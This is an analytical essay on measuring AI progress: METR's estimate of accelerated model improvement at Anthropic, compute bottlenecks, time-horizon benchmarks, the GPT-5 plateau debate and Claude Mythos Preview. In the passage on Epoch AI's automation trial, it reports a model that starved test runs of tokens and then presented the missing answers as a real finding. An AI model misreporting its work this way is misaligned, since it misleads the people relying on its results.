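Public benchmarks cover released models, often months after a developer has begun using them internally. METR had access to more recent data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees of Anthropic and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

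METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

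With models from all developers included, the estimate falls to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Epoch AI's public scores show a similar gap. Anthropic's best model rose from 150 in November 2025 to 174 a year later, and this 24-point gain is 1.7 times the trend of 14 points a year. The best model from any company rose from 153 to 174, about 1.5 times the trend. Comparing two endpoints is crude, and revisions may have inflated the November score, but the comparison suggests that part of Anthropic's speed-up came from catching up with its competitors. The 1.4 figure is therefore more relevant to a forecast of the whole frontier.

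Critics also disagree about whether the recent scores show a steeper slope or a jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, with the same rate of improvement before and after. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Adding the newer internal models raised an earlier Anthropic estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. This fit depends on a guess that one of METR's unnamed models belongs to the Mythos family. The acceleration it shows is smaller than METR's headline figure but still substantial.

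METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. It guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this guess. METR says Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

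The estimate matters for Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided AI is plausibly the cause. The company has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), thinks it already has. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the review and didn't see the redacted material.

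### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Suppose training compute grows by c orders of magnitude a year and software efficiency by s. Effective compute then grows by c + s. If total growth doubles while c stays the same, software growth has to rise to a new rate, s′:

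c + s′ = 2(c + s)

s′ = c + 2s

s′/s = 2 + c/s

If compute and software had been contributing equally, c/s is 1 and software has to improve three times as fast. If software had been contributing twice as much as compute, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. These are the ends of Cotra's range, though she then uses 2x to 3x to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. With compute growing 5x a year, the multiple is 3.5 if software had been growing 3x a year and 2.7 if it had been growing 10x.

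Better software comes from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally, so software progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If experiment compute doesn't speed up, her range of 2x to 3x faster software progress requires 4x to 9x as much labour.

The same reasoning works for any speed-up g. Software growth must rise by g + (g − 1) × c/s, and labour by the square of that. With c equal to s, METR's estimates imply:

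| Speed-up in overall progress | Software growth must rise | Labour must rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x (METR's lowest analysis) | 1.2x | 1.4x |
| 1.4x (all developers) | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| 1.9x (main estimate) | 2.8x | 7.8x |
| 2.9x (METR's highest analysis) | 4.8x | 23x |

So the labour figure is far more uncertain than the speed-up it is calculated from. These rows also attribute the whole speed-up to AI. If AI caused only 80% of the main estimate's acceleration, the speed-up from AI is 1.72x, and the labour figure falls from 7.8x to about 6x.

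Cotra then adjusts her estimate upwards. Faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so each new one takes more work. The human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing just to sustain the new pace. She guesses that this contribution is now worth about a tenfold increase in labour, as if everyone at Anthropic lived through ten working days for each day outside. Replacing each researcher with a team of ten would help less, because ten people get in each other's way.

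Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain, about 12x. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both figures are rough and people can't easily judge how long their work would have taken without AI. The calculation also assumes that each point on the index always takes the same amount of effective compute. If reinforcement learning temporarily reduced the effective compute needed per point, Anthropic could have doubled its pace with a smaller improvement in software and much less extra labour.

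### Has compute become a bottleneck?

According to the subtitle of Cotra's essay, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on how far extra labour can speed up research when compute doesn't grow any faster.

Tom Davidson of Forethought divides the feedback loop into three steps in *Updates from METR report* (2026): more capable models provide more research labour, the extra labour adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces more capable models. He thinks the recent data show that the first step is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the ECI brought a large increase in labour. The last step also looks a little stronger, because some recent progress came from improvements that were easier to make, such as those from reinforcement learning.

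On the middle step, Davidson concludes that the speed-up rules out the strictest views of compute as a bottleneck. Those views imply that research can move only as fast as its slower input, so progress should hardly have changed when labour accelerated and compute did not. If METR is right about the cause, the speed-up is also evidence against Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that compute for experiments, rather than the supply of researchers, limits the discovery of better methods.

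A bottleneck could still appear later, and Davidson always considered that more plausible. For example, a third of each research project's time might go on experiments that AI can't shorten, and the rest on labour. With labour ten times as fast, a project would take 1/3 + 2/30, or 0.4, of its old time, so research would run 2.5 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast labour, it would run only three times as fast. Cotra's figures of a tenfold gain in labour and a two- to threefold gain in software fit this example as well as they fit her own model. In her model, another tenfold gain in labour would roughly triple the speed of research again, but in this example it would increase the speed by less than 20%.

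Davidson also acknowledges that software progress may depend on gains that appear only in larger training runs, in which case labour alone couldn't sustain it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Davidson counts this as evidence against such a dependence, though he still thinks a later shortage of compute for experiments is plausible. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the finding. Davidson thinks AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but that a runaway acceleration afterwards "still could go either way". Even without a runaway acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

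### When models outgrow the tests

METR (2026) explained in a February progress report that most tasks in its original suite took people eight hours or less. Once models could complete most of these tasks, the suite could no longer measure their horizons precisely. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference equal to 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

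Cotra's own forecast shows that one such estimate can easily mislead. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The result for Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and in March she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. By November, with longer tasks in the suite, METR's figure for public models had reached 27 hours. Her original forecast now looks quite good, though she made it with the older set of tasks in mind.

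METR can raise the limit by adding longer tasks, but calibrating them takes a lot of skilled work. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours. METR therefore estimates the length of many long tasks instead of measuring it, and its horizon estimates get less certain as models improve.

### Judgment and real work

In its November update, METR tried to test models on work that software can't grade. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

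Models are improving at such tasks. METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" in designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But two verbal grades from human judges aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, a researcher who worked on the update, expects it to remain hard to establish trends on this kind of work.

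Developers' records of their own work also give much shorter horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons it extrapolates from ECI scores. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap would matter less than its size suggests, because real work would improve as fast as the benchmarks, only later. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is too short to establish a trend, particularly since employees probably give harder work to better models. But his argument is a good reason not to read METR's 27 hours as the length of job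 a company can hand over to an AI.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's trial of AI models on its own employees' work. In the October 2026 round, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements for human work on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of their work or sent it back for revision. The models may have met the easier requirements first, so they weren't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job.

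Most of the mistakes were failures of judgment. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to work from, but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

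No model passed in Hong's November round either, partly because Hong and colleagues had already removed one task, making basic charts, from the trial. They removed it because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

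## Why might one disappointing model not settle the trajectory?

The trends in capability scores and time horizons are estimated from dozens of models, but public arguments about AI progress often focus on a single release. After OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August, many commentators wrongly concluded that progress had reached a plateau. By November 2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was 24 points above GPT-5's. That gain was as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and took about half as long. There were already several reasons to doubt the plateau when GPT-5 came out, and most of them are equally good reasons for caution about a model that does surprisingly well.

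### Two disappointing releases

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) calls GPT-4.5 the company's "largest and most knowledgeable model yet". OpenAI pre-trained it with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and charged accordingly. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, lists prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which were 15 and 10 times those of GPT-4o.

GPT-4.5 had broader knowledge and a more natural manner. But the blogger tmychow notes in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that OpenAI's launch video showed it losing to o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost a fiftieth as much. According to Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, the first version of the system card stated that the model "is not a frontier model", but OpenAI soon removed the line. Six weeks after the release, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model.

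Expectations for GPT-5 were higher still. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each astonished people who followed the field, and they then waited 29 months after GPT-4 for GPT-5. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that GPT-5 did about as well as OpenAI's own o3 on several coding benchmarks, and much worse than xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. The launch made things worse because some of OpenAI's charts had bars that didn't match their numbers, and the company withdrew its older models without warning, then quickly reversed the decision.

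François Fleuret, a researcher at Meta, wrote, "We are seeing the plateau: just scaling up is coming to an end." Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the idea that scaling is enough, said that the field had "reached a point of diminishing returns". In his first review, *GPT-5 hot take*, he granted "good progress on many fronts" but called the model "still part of the pack, not a giant leap forward". *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) quotes the computer scientist David Bader as saying that "the improvements are slowing down".

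Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collects similar verdicts from *New Scientist*, the *New Yorker* and the *Financial Times*, and argues that they affected policy. Two days after GPT-5's launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Soon afterwards the administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China. The timing doesn't prove that GPT-5 influenced the decision, but officials were clearly paying attention.

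Newport makes the fullest argument for a plateau in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He credits larger models and more pre-training text for the leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4. After GPT-4, he writes, developers kept scaling up but "saw diminishing returns in capability gains", so they turned to post-training. He compares pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He thinks post-training can raise scores on particular benchmarks and make somewhat better products, but can't keep producing large leaps. Marcus told him that few companies were calling the 2025 models much more useful than the 2024 models.

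Newport's argument deserves more weight than the one-line verdicts because it gives a cause for the slowdown instead of inferring a slowdown from a single launch. It was also partly right. Developers had moved their effort to post-training, and the clearest evidence of faster progress since then comes from mathematics and programming, where post-training works best. But he underestimated how much post-training could still add.

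### What later models scored

Suppose progress had slowed to half its earlier rate on the day GPT-5 came out. The record on the ECI would then have risen by 7 points a year instead of 14. Scores from Epoch AI make it possible to compare both rates with what happened:

| Record model | Released | Score | At 14 points a year | At 7 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
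| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.3 | 151.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 153.9 | 152.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 154.8 | 152.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.9 | 155.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 161.7 | 155.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.6 | 158.8 |

In October 2025 the sceptics still looked right, since the record had risen by only 0.3 points in two months. By December the record was back on the faster trend line, and it has stayed near or above that line since. Anthropic's annualised revenue also more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which is hard to explain if newer models improved only on benchmarks.

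GPT-5 itself was also roughly on the trend. A straight line through the five record-setting reasoning models before it, from o1-mini to o3-pro, predicts a score of 150.5 for its release date, and its actual score is 150. Epoch AI set that score by definition to fix the scale's units, but the choice of units doesn't affect whether GPT-5 falls on the line.

### GPT-5 was a smaller run than GPT-4.5

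People expected GPT-5 to repeat earlier leaps, which had followed roughly hundredfold increases in pre-training compute. Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5 at OpenAI, confirmed that its training involved no such increase. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-5's performance is not evidence of what a much larger training run would achieve.

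Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's choice to the high returns on post-training, which still took only a small part of the budget. Around September 2024, developers learned to train reasoning models and found that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute.

By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, a model that took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could give way to one that took $20 million and $2 million. The cost of the final run falls from $202 million to $22 million, or by almost one order of magnitude. (The cost of developing the model falls by less, because researchers need many experiments to make the techniques work.)

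Applying the same techniques to GPT-4.5 should have produced an even better model, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time. In reinforcement learning the model must attempt many tasks, which is slower and more expensive with a large model. Developers also need trial runs and a good supply of training tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and some people had been expecting a "GPT-5" since November 2023. So OpenAI scaled up post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

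OpenAI also lacked the chips for a hundredfold increase in training compute over GPT-4, which it reportedly trained on 25,000 Nvidia A100s for about three months. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that 100 times as much compute would take 800,000 of the newer H100s, running for months. He estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, many of them in use for serving users and running experiments. At the usual growth of 5x a year, a hundredfold increase takes nearly three years, so a GPT-5 trained with 100 times GPT-4's compute was not due until about the beginning of 2026.

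In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that post-training would soon stop being cheap to scale, and that OpenAI would probably train GPT-6 with more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch seems to have been right, since the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is nearly four times the 2.5 × 10²⁶ that tmychow's figures imply for GPT-4.5's pre-training. OpenAI probably would not have returned to larger runs if GPT-4.5 had convinced it that they were useless.

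### Did GPT-4.5 fall short of the scaling trend?

GPT-4.5 is better evidence for the sceptics than GPT-5, because it really was a larger training run. tmychow needed models that differed mainly in compute to test whether GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute should have allowed. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta's methods probably improved little in that time, so most of the difference between the models should come from compute.

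He fitted the relationship between pre-training compute and benchmark scores in these models, then extended it to GPT-4.5's estimated compute. GPT-4.5 did as well as the extrapolation predicted, or slightly better. He got a very similar result when he started from GPT-4's scores and added the gain expected from a 160-fold increase in effective compute, which combines ten times the compute with two years of better methods at 4x a year.

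This is good evidence that the returns to pre-training had not collapsed, but it can't rule out a modest decline. The largest Llama 3 model used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the fitted line has to be extrapolated across a further sixfold increase in compute. GPT-4.5 also came out later and had OpenAI's post-training, which could have raised its scores enough to hide weaker gains from scale. One reader of the post pointed out that nobody can separate the effects of scale and post-training without access to the base models.

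Epoch AI's scores show a similar pattern. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, which is 2 points above the trend line for non-reasoning models and 6 points below the line for reasoning models. That was a good result for a model without reasoning training, but o1, released ten weeks earlier, scored 142.7. A sceptic can fairly reply that the non-reasoning line is rather flat. GPT-4.5 scored 11 points higher than GPT-4 after two years and a tenfold increase in compute, while OpenAI gained 14 points in the seven months between GPT-4o and o1, mostly from post-training.

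### Version numbers and baselines

OpenAI decides which model gets a new number, and it seems to have changed its mind several times about which one to call GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 probably began as an attempt at GPT-5. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Wildeford repeats a rumour that o1 and o3 were also candidates for the name.

If OpenAI had called o1 "GPT-5" in December 2024, without changing any model's abilities, GPT-5 would have scored 16 points above GPT-4, and few people would have spoken of a plateau. The model actually released as GPT-5 in August 2025 would then have been a respectable follow-up, scoring 7 points higher than o1 after eight months.

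The name GPT-5 covers more than one model. In ChatGPT, a router sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI lists the fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and the reasoning model as the successor to o3, which was less than four months old when GPT-5 came out.

Whether GPT-5 looks like a leap therefore depends on the model it is compared with. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5*, makes this point: the step was small because o1 and o3 had already covered much of the distance from GPT-4. Time horizons show how little the choice of baseline matters once the time between releases is taken into account. Epoch AI reports that the horizon grew 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and the figures for o3 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026):

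| Comparison | Time between releases | Growth in time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 months | 36x | 6.6 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | 25x | 6.2 months |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 3.7 months | 1.5x | 6.7 months |

Here, a 1.5-fold gain and a 25-fold gain reflect almost the same rate of progress, although the first feels like a disappointment and the second like a revolution.

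Old benchmarks can understate progress because models that already score high have little room to improve. *New Scientist* reported that on many benchmarks GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The reporter later gave Obsolete two examples. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. GPT-5 could not have matched GPT-4's 67-point gain, because only 33 points remained. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, GPT-4 had already reached 86%. On the harder programming test SWE-bench Verified, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

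### Other laboratories and other aims

Marcus criticized GPT-5 for scoring lower than Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI but a poor argument for a general plateau, because another company's model was further ahead. Since GPT-4, competition has made it much harder for any one company to astonish people, because rivals release models almost every month and users compare each new one with the best alternative.

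One company can also release a disappointing model while the frontier keeps advancing. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 133 on the ECI, only 4 points more than Meta's best model from the previous July. Anyone who followed only Meta would have seen progress slow sharply, but ten days after Maverick, OpenAI released o3, which scored 147.

OpenAI may also have put usefulness and affordability ahead of the highest score. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had mainly pushed for "real-world utility and mass accessibility/affordability". Wildeford estimates that about 98% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users paid nothing, so a cheap, fast model was worth a lot to the company. According to Obsolete, processing a million tokens cost $37.50 with GPT-4 and $3.44 with GPT-5, a roughly elevenfold reduction (about one order of magnitude) that capability scores don't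 measure.

Epoch AI is less sure that cost explains much. If OpenAI had only wanted a cheap model, it could have trained a large one and distilled it into a smaller one. It is also easy to think of a motive after a disappointment, so this kind of explanation should count for less than the evidence on compute, although people could at least check the price at the time.

### GPT-5's place on the time-horizon trend

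Before METR published its result, Wildeford's model of the trend predicted that GPT-5 would have a time horizon of 2 hours and 54 minutes, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes, 21% below Wildeford's central forecast, yet its chief executive, Beth Barnes, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend". Forecasters can fit the trend to different models and periods, and GPT-5 was close enough to the trend that this choice determined whether it was above or below.

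The measurement was also too uncertain to settle the matter, with a confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Replacing a few of the tasks it always completes with ones it always fails, or the reverse, could therefore change its score considerably.

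In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228. GPT-5's measured horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, though the model hadn't changed. That correction equals more than four months of progress at the historical doubling time of seven months, and it was larger than the shortfall from Wildeford's forecast. It doesn't prove that GPT-5 beat the trend, because the new tasks also raised some other models' horizons (o3's by 29%), and the new interval for GPT-5, 117 to 480 minutes, is still very wide.

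### How much evidence one model provides

A simple example shows roughly how far one result should change a forecast. Suppose scores on some index rise 14 points a year, and a slowdown would reduce that to 7. Individual models' scores are normally distributed around the true trend line, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The probability of a model landing x points from the line is proportional to e^(−x²/18), where 18 is twice the square of the standard deviation.

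Six months after the possible slowdown, the fast line has risen 7 points and the slow line 3.5. A disappointing model lands exactly on the slow line, so x is 0 if progress has slowed and 3.5 if it hasn't. That result is e^(12.25/18), or about 2, times as likely if progress has slowed. Someone who had given a slowdown a 20% chance should raise that to 33%, which is a meaningful change but far from enough to conclude that progress has plateaued.

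Repeated disappointments are much stronger evidence, partly because the lines keep moving apart. If four models land exactly on the slow line over a year, the odds multiply:

| Months after the possible slowdown | Gap between the lines | Odds for a slowdown from this model | Odds from all models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 points | 1.2 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 6 | 3.5 points | 2 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
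| 9 | 5.25 points | 4.6 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 12 | 7 points | 15 to 1 | 165 to 1 |

The same person should now be 98% confident that progress has slowed.

Multiplying the odds is valid only if the models' errors are independent, and often they aren't. Researchers test the models on many of the same tasks. Several models may share a base model, or come from one company that is having a bad year. If half of the variance in each model's error came from a source common to all four, the odds would fall from 165 to 1 to about 30 to 1. An error that grows over the year is worse, because it can look exactly like a slowdown. Such an error could arise if developers gradually moved on to skills the index doesn't measure.

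Commentators also tend to pick out models because they disappoint. Even if the trend has not changed, when companies make ten major releases a year with independent errors, there is an even chance that at least one will be 4.5 points or more below the trend line.

The same method works on the real scores after GPT-5. GPT-5 Pro's small gain in October 2025 favours a slowdown over the old rate by only 1.2 to 1, while Claude Fable 5's score the following June favours the old rate by 11 to 1. In its April 2026 study of whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI left out each model in turn and checked whether a different curve then fitted best, to avoid relying on any one model.

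### What a disappointing release can still show

A model that only keeps pace with the existing trend can still be evidence against a forecast of faster progress. After OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, some forecasters thought that scaling up reinforcement learning might bring extremely fast gains within the year. Wildeford argues that if they were right, GPT-5 should have been a leap, so its modest improvement is strong evidence against the idea. He did not change his own median date for artificial general intelligence, which remained 2033.

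Ryan Greenblatt drew a similar conclusion in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought models might reach a time horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, but they had reached little more than two. He cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, but his probability for 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. He thought progress on METR's measure was about 50% faster than the historical rate, though perhaps because of a single jump when o3 came out.

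Greenblatt also inferred that pre-training was bringing weaker returns than it used to. GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pre-trained model, which suggested to him that OpenAI expected less from more pre-training than from more reinforcement learning. The same fact puzzled Wildeford, who had hoped to see what GPT-4.5 could do with reasoning training. He wondered whether OpenAI had passed it over for speed or because the larger base model didn't help.

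The inference is reasonable, but it concerns the returns to pre-training relative to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning was so cheap in 2025 that a sensible company would have preferred it even if pre-training worked as well as ever. GPT-4.5's price and early retirement are better evidence that customers got too little from pre-training alone. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* similarly interprets the falling prices as a sign that developers can't get much stronger systems just by making models bigger. Grok 4 also fits this view, because xAI used more compute on it than any developer had previously used on a model, yet GPT-5 beat it. But xAI's methods may have been less efficient.

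One of Greenblatt's readers asked whether he was changing his mind too much over a single model. With hindsight, he was somewhat too pessimistic. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days. At that rate, they would have grown from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes to about 15 hours by November 2026. METR's figure that month was up to 27 hours, on a newer set of tasks.

### An unusually strong model: Claude Mythos Preview

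In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and at first gave it only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. On AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, it scored about 8 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. At the earlier rate of progress, a gain of that size would have taken six months. Many people took the jump as a sign that AI progress had sped up sharply.

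Anthropic estimated the change in its models' rate of improvement by fitting one line to its older models and another to its newer ones. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86x) if the second line starts at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (4.28x) if it starts one model later, at Opus 4.6. Moving the break by one model more than doubles the new slope, so that slope depends mostly on a single score.

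The same post illustrates what a lasting change might mean by supposing that progress had become about three times as fast, with time horizons doubling every month. By the end of 2026, models would then be able to do tasks that take a person more than five years. METR's November figure of 27 hours was about 1/400 of that. The post treats this scenario as unlikely and Mythos Preview as a probable outlier. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after the announcement, was back on the old trend.

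Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* puts Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead of the trend among Anthropic's models, but only one to two months ahead of the trend across all laboratories. The error range for the lower estimate runs from one month behind to almost four months ahead. Even this may overstate the lead, because the comparison dates Mythos Preview from its announcement and every other model from its general release. OpenAI's o3 would also have looked far ahead of the trend if forecasters had dated it from its first demonstration, four months before its release.

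Some of the scores were suspect as well. Mythos Preview solved 93.9% of SWE-bench Verified, though OpenAI had found that at least 16.4% of the problems were faulty, often because the tests rejected correct solutions. The model must therefore have passed more than half of the faulty problems, which suggests it had memorised some answers.

The jump was larger in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks and puts the version that partners received seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Some of the comparisons behind sceptics' claim that GPT-5.5 was just as good used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests that both models had nearly mastered. Anthropic was therefore right to claim a large advance in writing code that exploits software flaws, but people who took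 this as a measure of general AI progress were generalising from one field.

Two months later Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5. It was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking tests, and Anthropic described its abilities in AI research as "on the expected trendline of improvement". There were still other signs of a faster trend. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Todd, had found Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above the time-horizon trend at a 50% success rate, though well within the error range. METR's estimate that autumn, which drew on many more models, suggests that the people who saw faster progress in Mythos Preview were right that progress had sped up. The estimate was 1.9x, almost the same as the lower of Anthropic's two April estimates and less than half of the higher one.

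## What would show that progress is really slowing?

People who expected AI progress to continue had an explanation for every disappointing model. They said that GPT-4.5 lacked reasoning training, GPT-5 was a fairly small training run, and Llama 4 reflected one company's bad year. Each explanation is reasonable, but if no release can count as evidence against their forecast, the forecast can't be tested and has almost no content.

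The objection is fair to anyone who finds a new excuse after each launch, but not to someone who makes a numerical forecast. Expecting the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to rise 14 points a year rules out many outcomes. In the example above, four models in a row on a line half as steep would have almost settled whether progress had slowed. But forecasters have to say in advance what would change their minds, so they need to know which kind of slowdown they are looking for.

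### Slower inputs or lower returns

The model of Whitfill and colleagues puts the two kinds into one equation:

horizon growth = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in software efficiency)

All three growth rates are in orders of magnitude per year, and γ is how many orders of magnitude the time horizon grows for each order of magnitude of effective compute. Progress slows if the inputs grow more slowly or if γ falls. The researchers estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times the compute with unchanged methods makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

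| Case | Effective compute (OOMs a year) | γ | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 1.2 | 0.45 | 6.7 months |
| Inputs grow half as fast | 0.6 | 0.45 | 13 months |
| Returns halve | 1.2 | 0.225 | 13 months |

Progress can slow because inputs such as compute are growing more slowly, or because each increase in inputs brings a smaller gain. The two look the same on a chart of time horizons but lead to different forecasts. If only the inputs have slowed, a training run ten times larger will still bring the usual gain once somebody can pay for it, but if returns have fallen, it will bring less, and spending more won't do much to restore the earlier pace.

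A slowdown in inputs is the easier kind to predict. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, Whitfill and colleagues find that models would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and that 80% reliability would come seven years late. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower rate. For example, if growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due one year later would be one year late, and a milestone due five years later would be five years late.

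Those results assume that only compute limits the discovery of better methods. If human researchers matter too, and companies keep hiring at the usual rate, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Neither estimate accounts for AI doing the research.

The dates already look too late. A working month is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings beyond the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach a one-month horizon around September 2027, before the projected slowdown in compute begins. Treating horizon growth as roughly proportional to compute growth may still be useful, but the relationship can't be exact, because horizon growth has sped up since 2024 without a matching rise in compute growth.

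### Larger runs that gain too little

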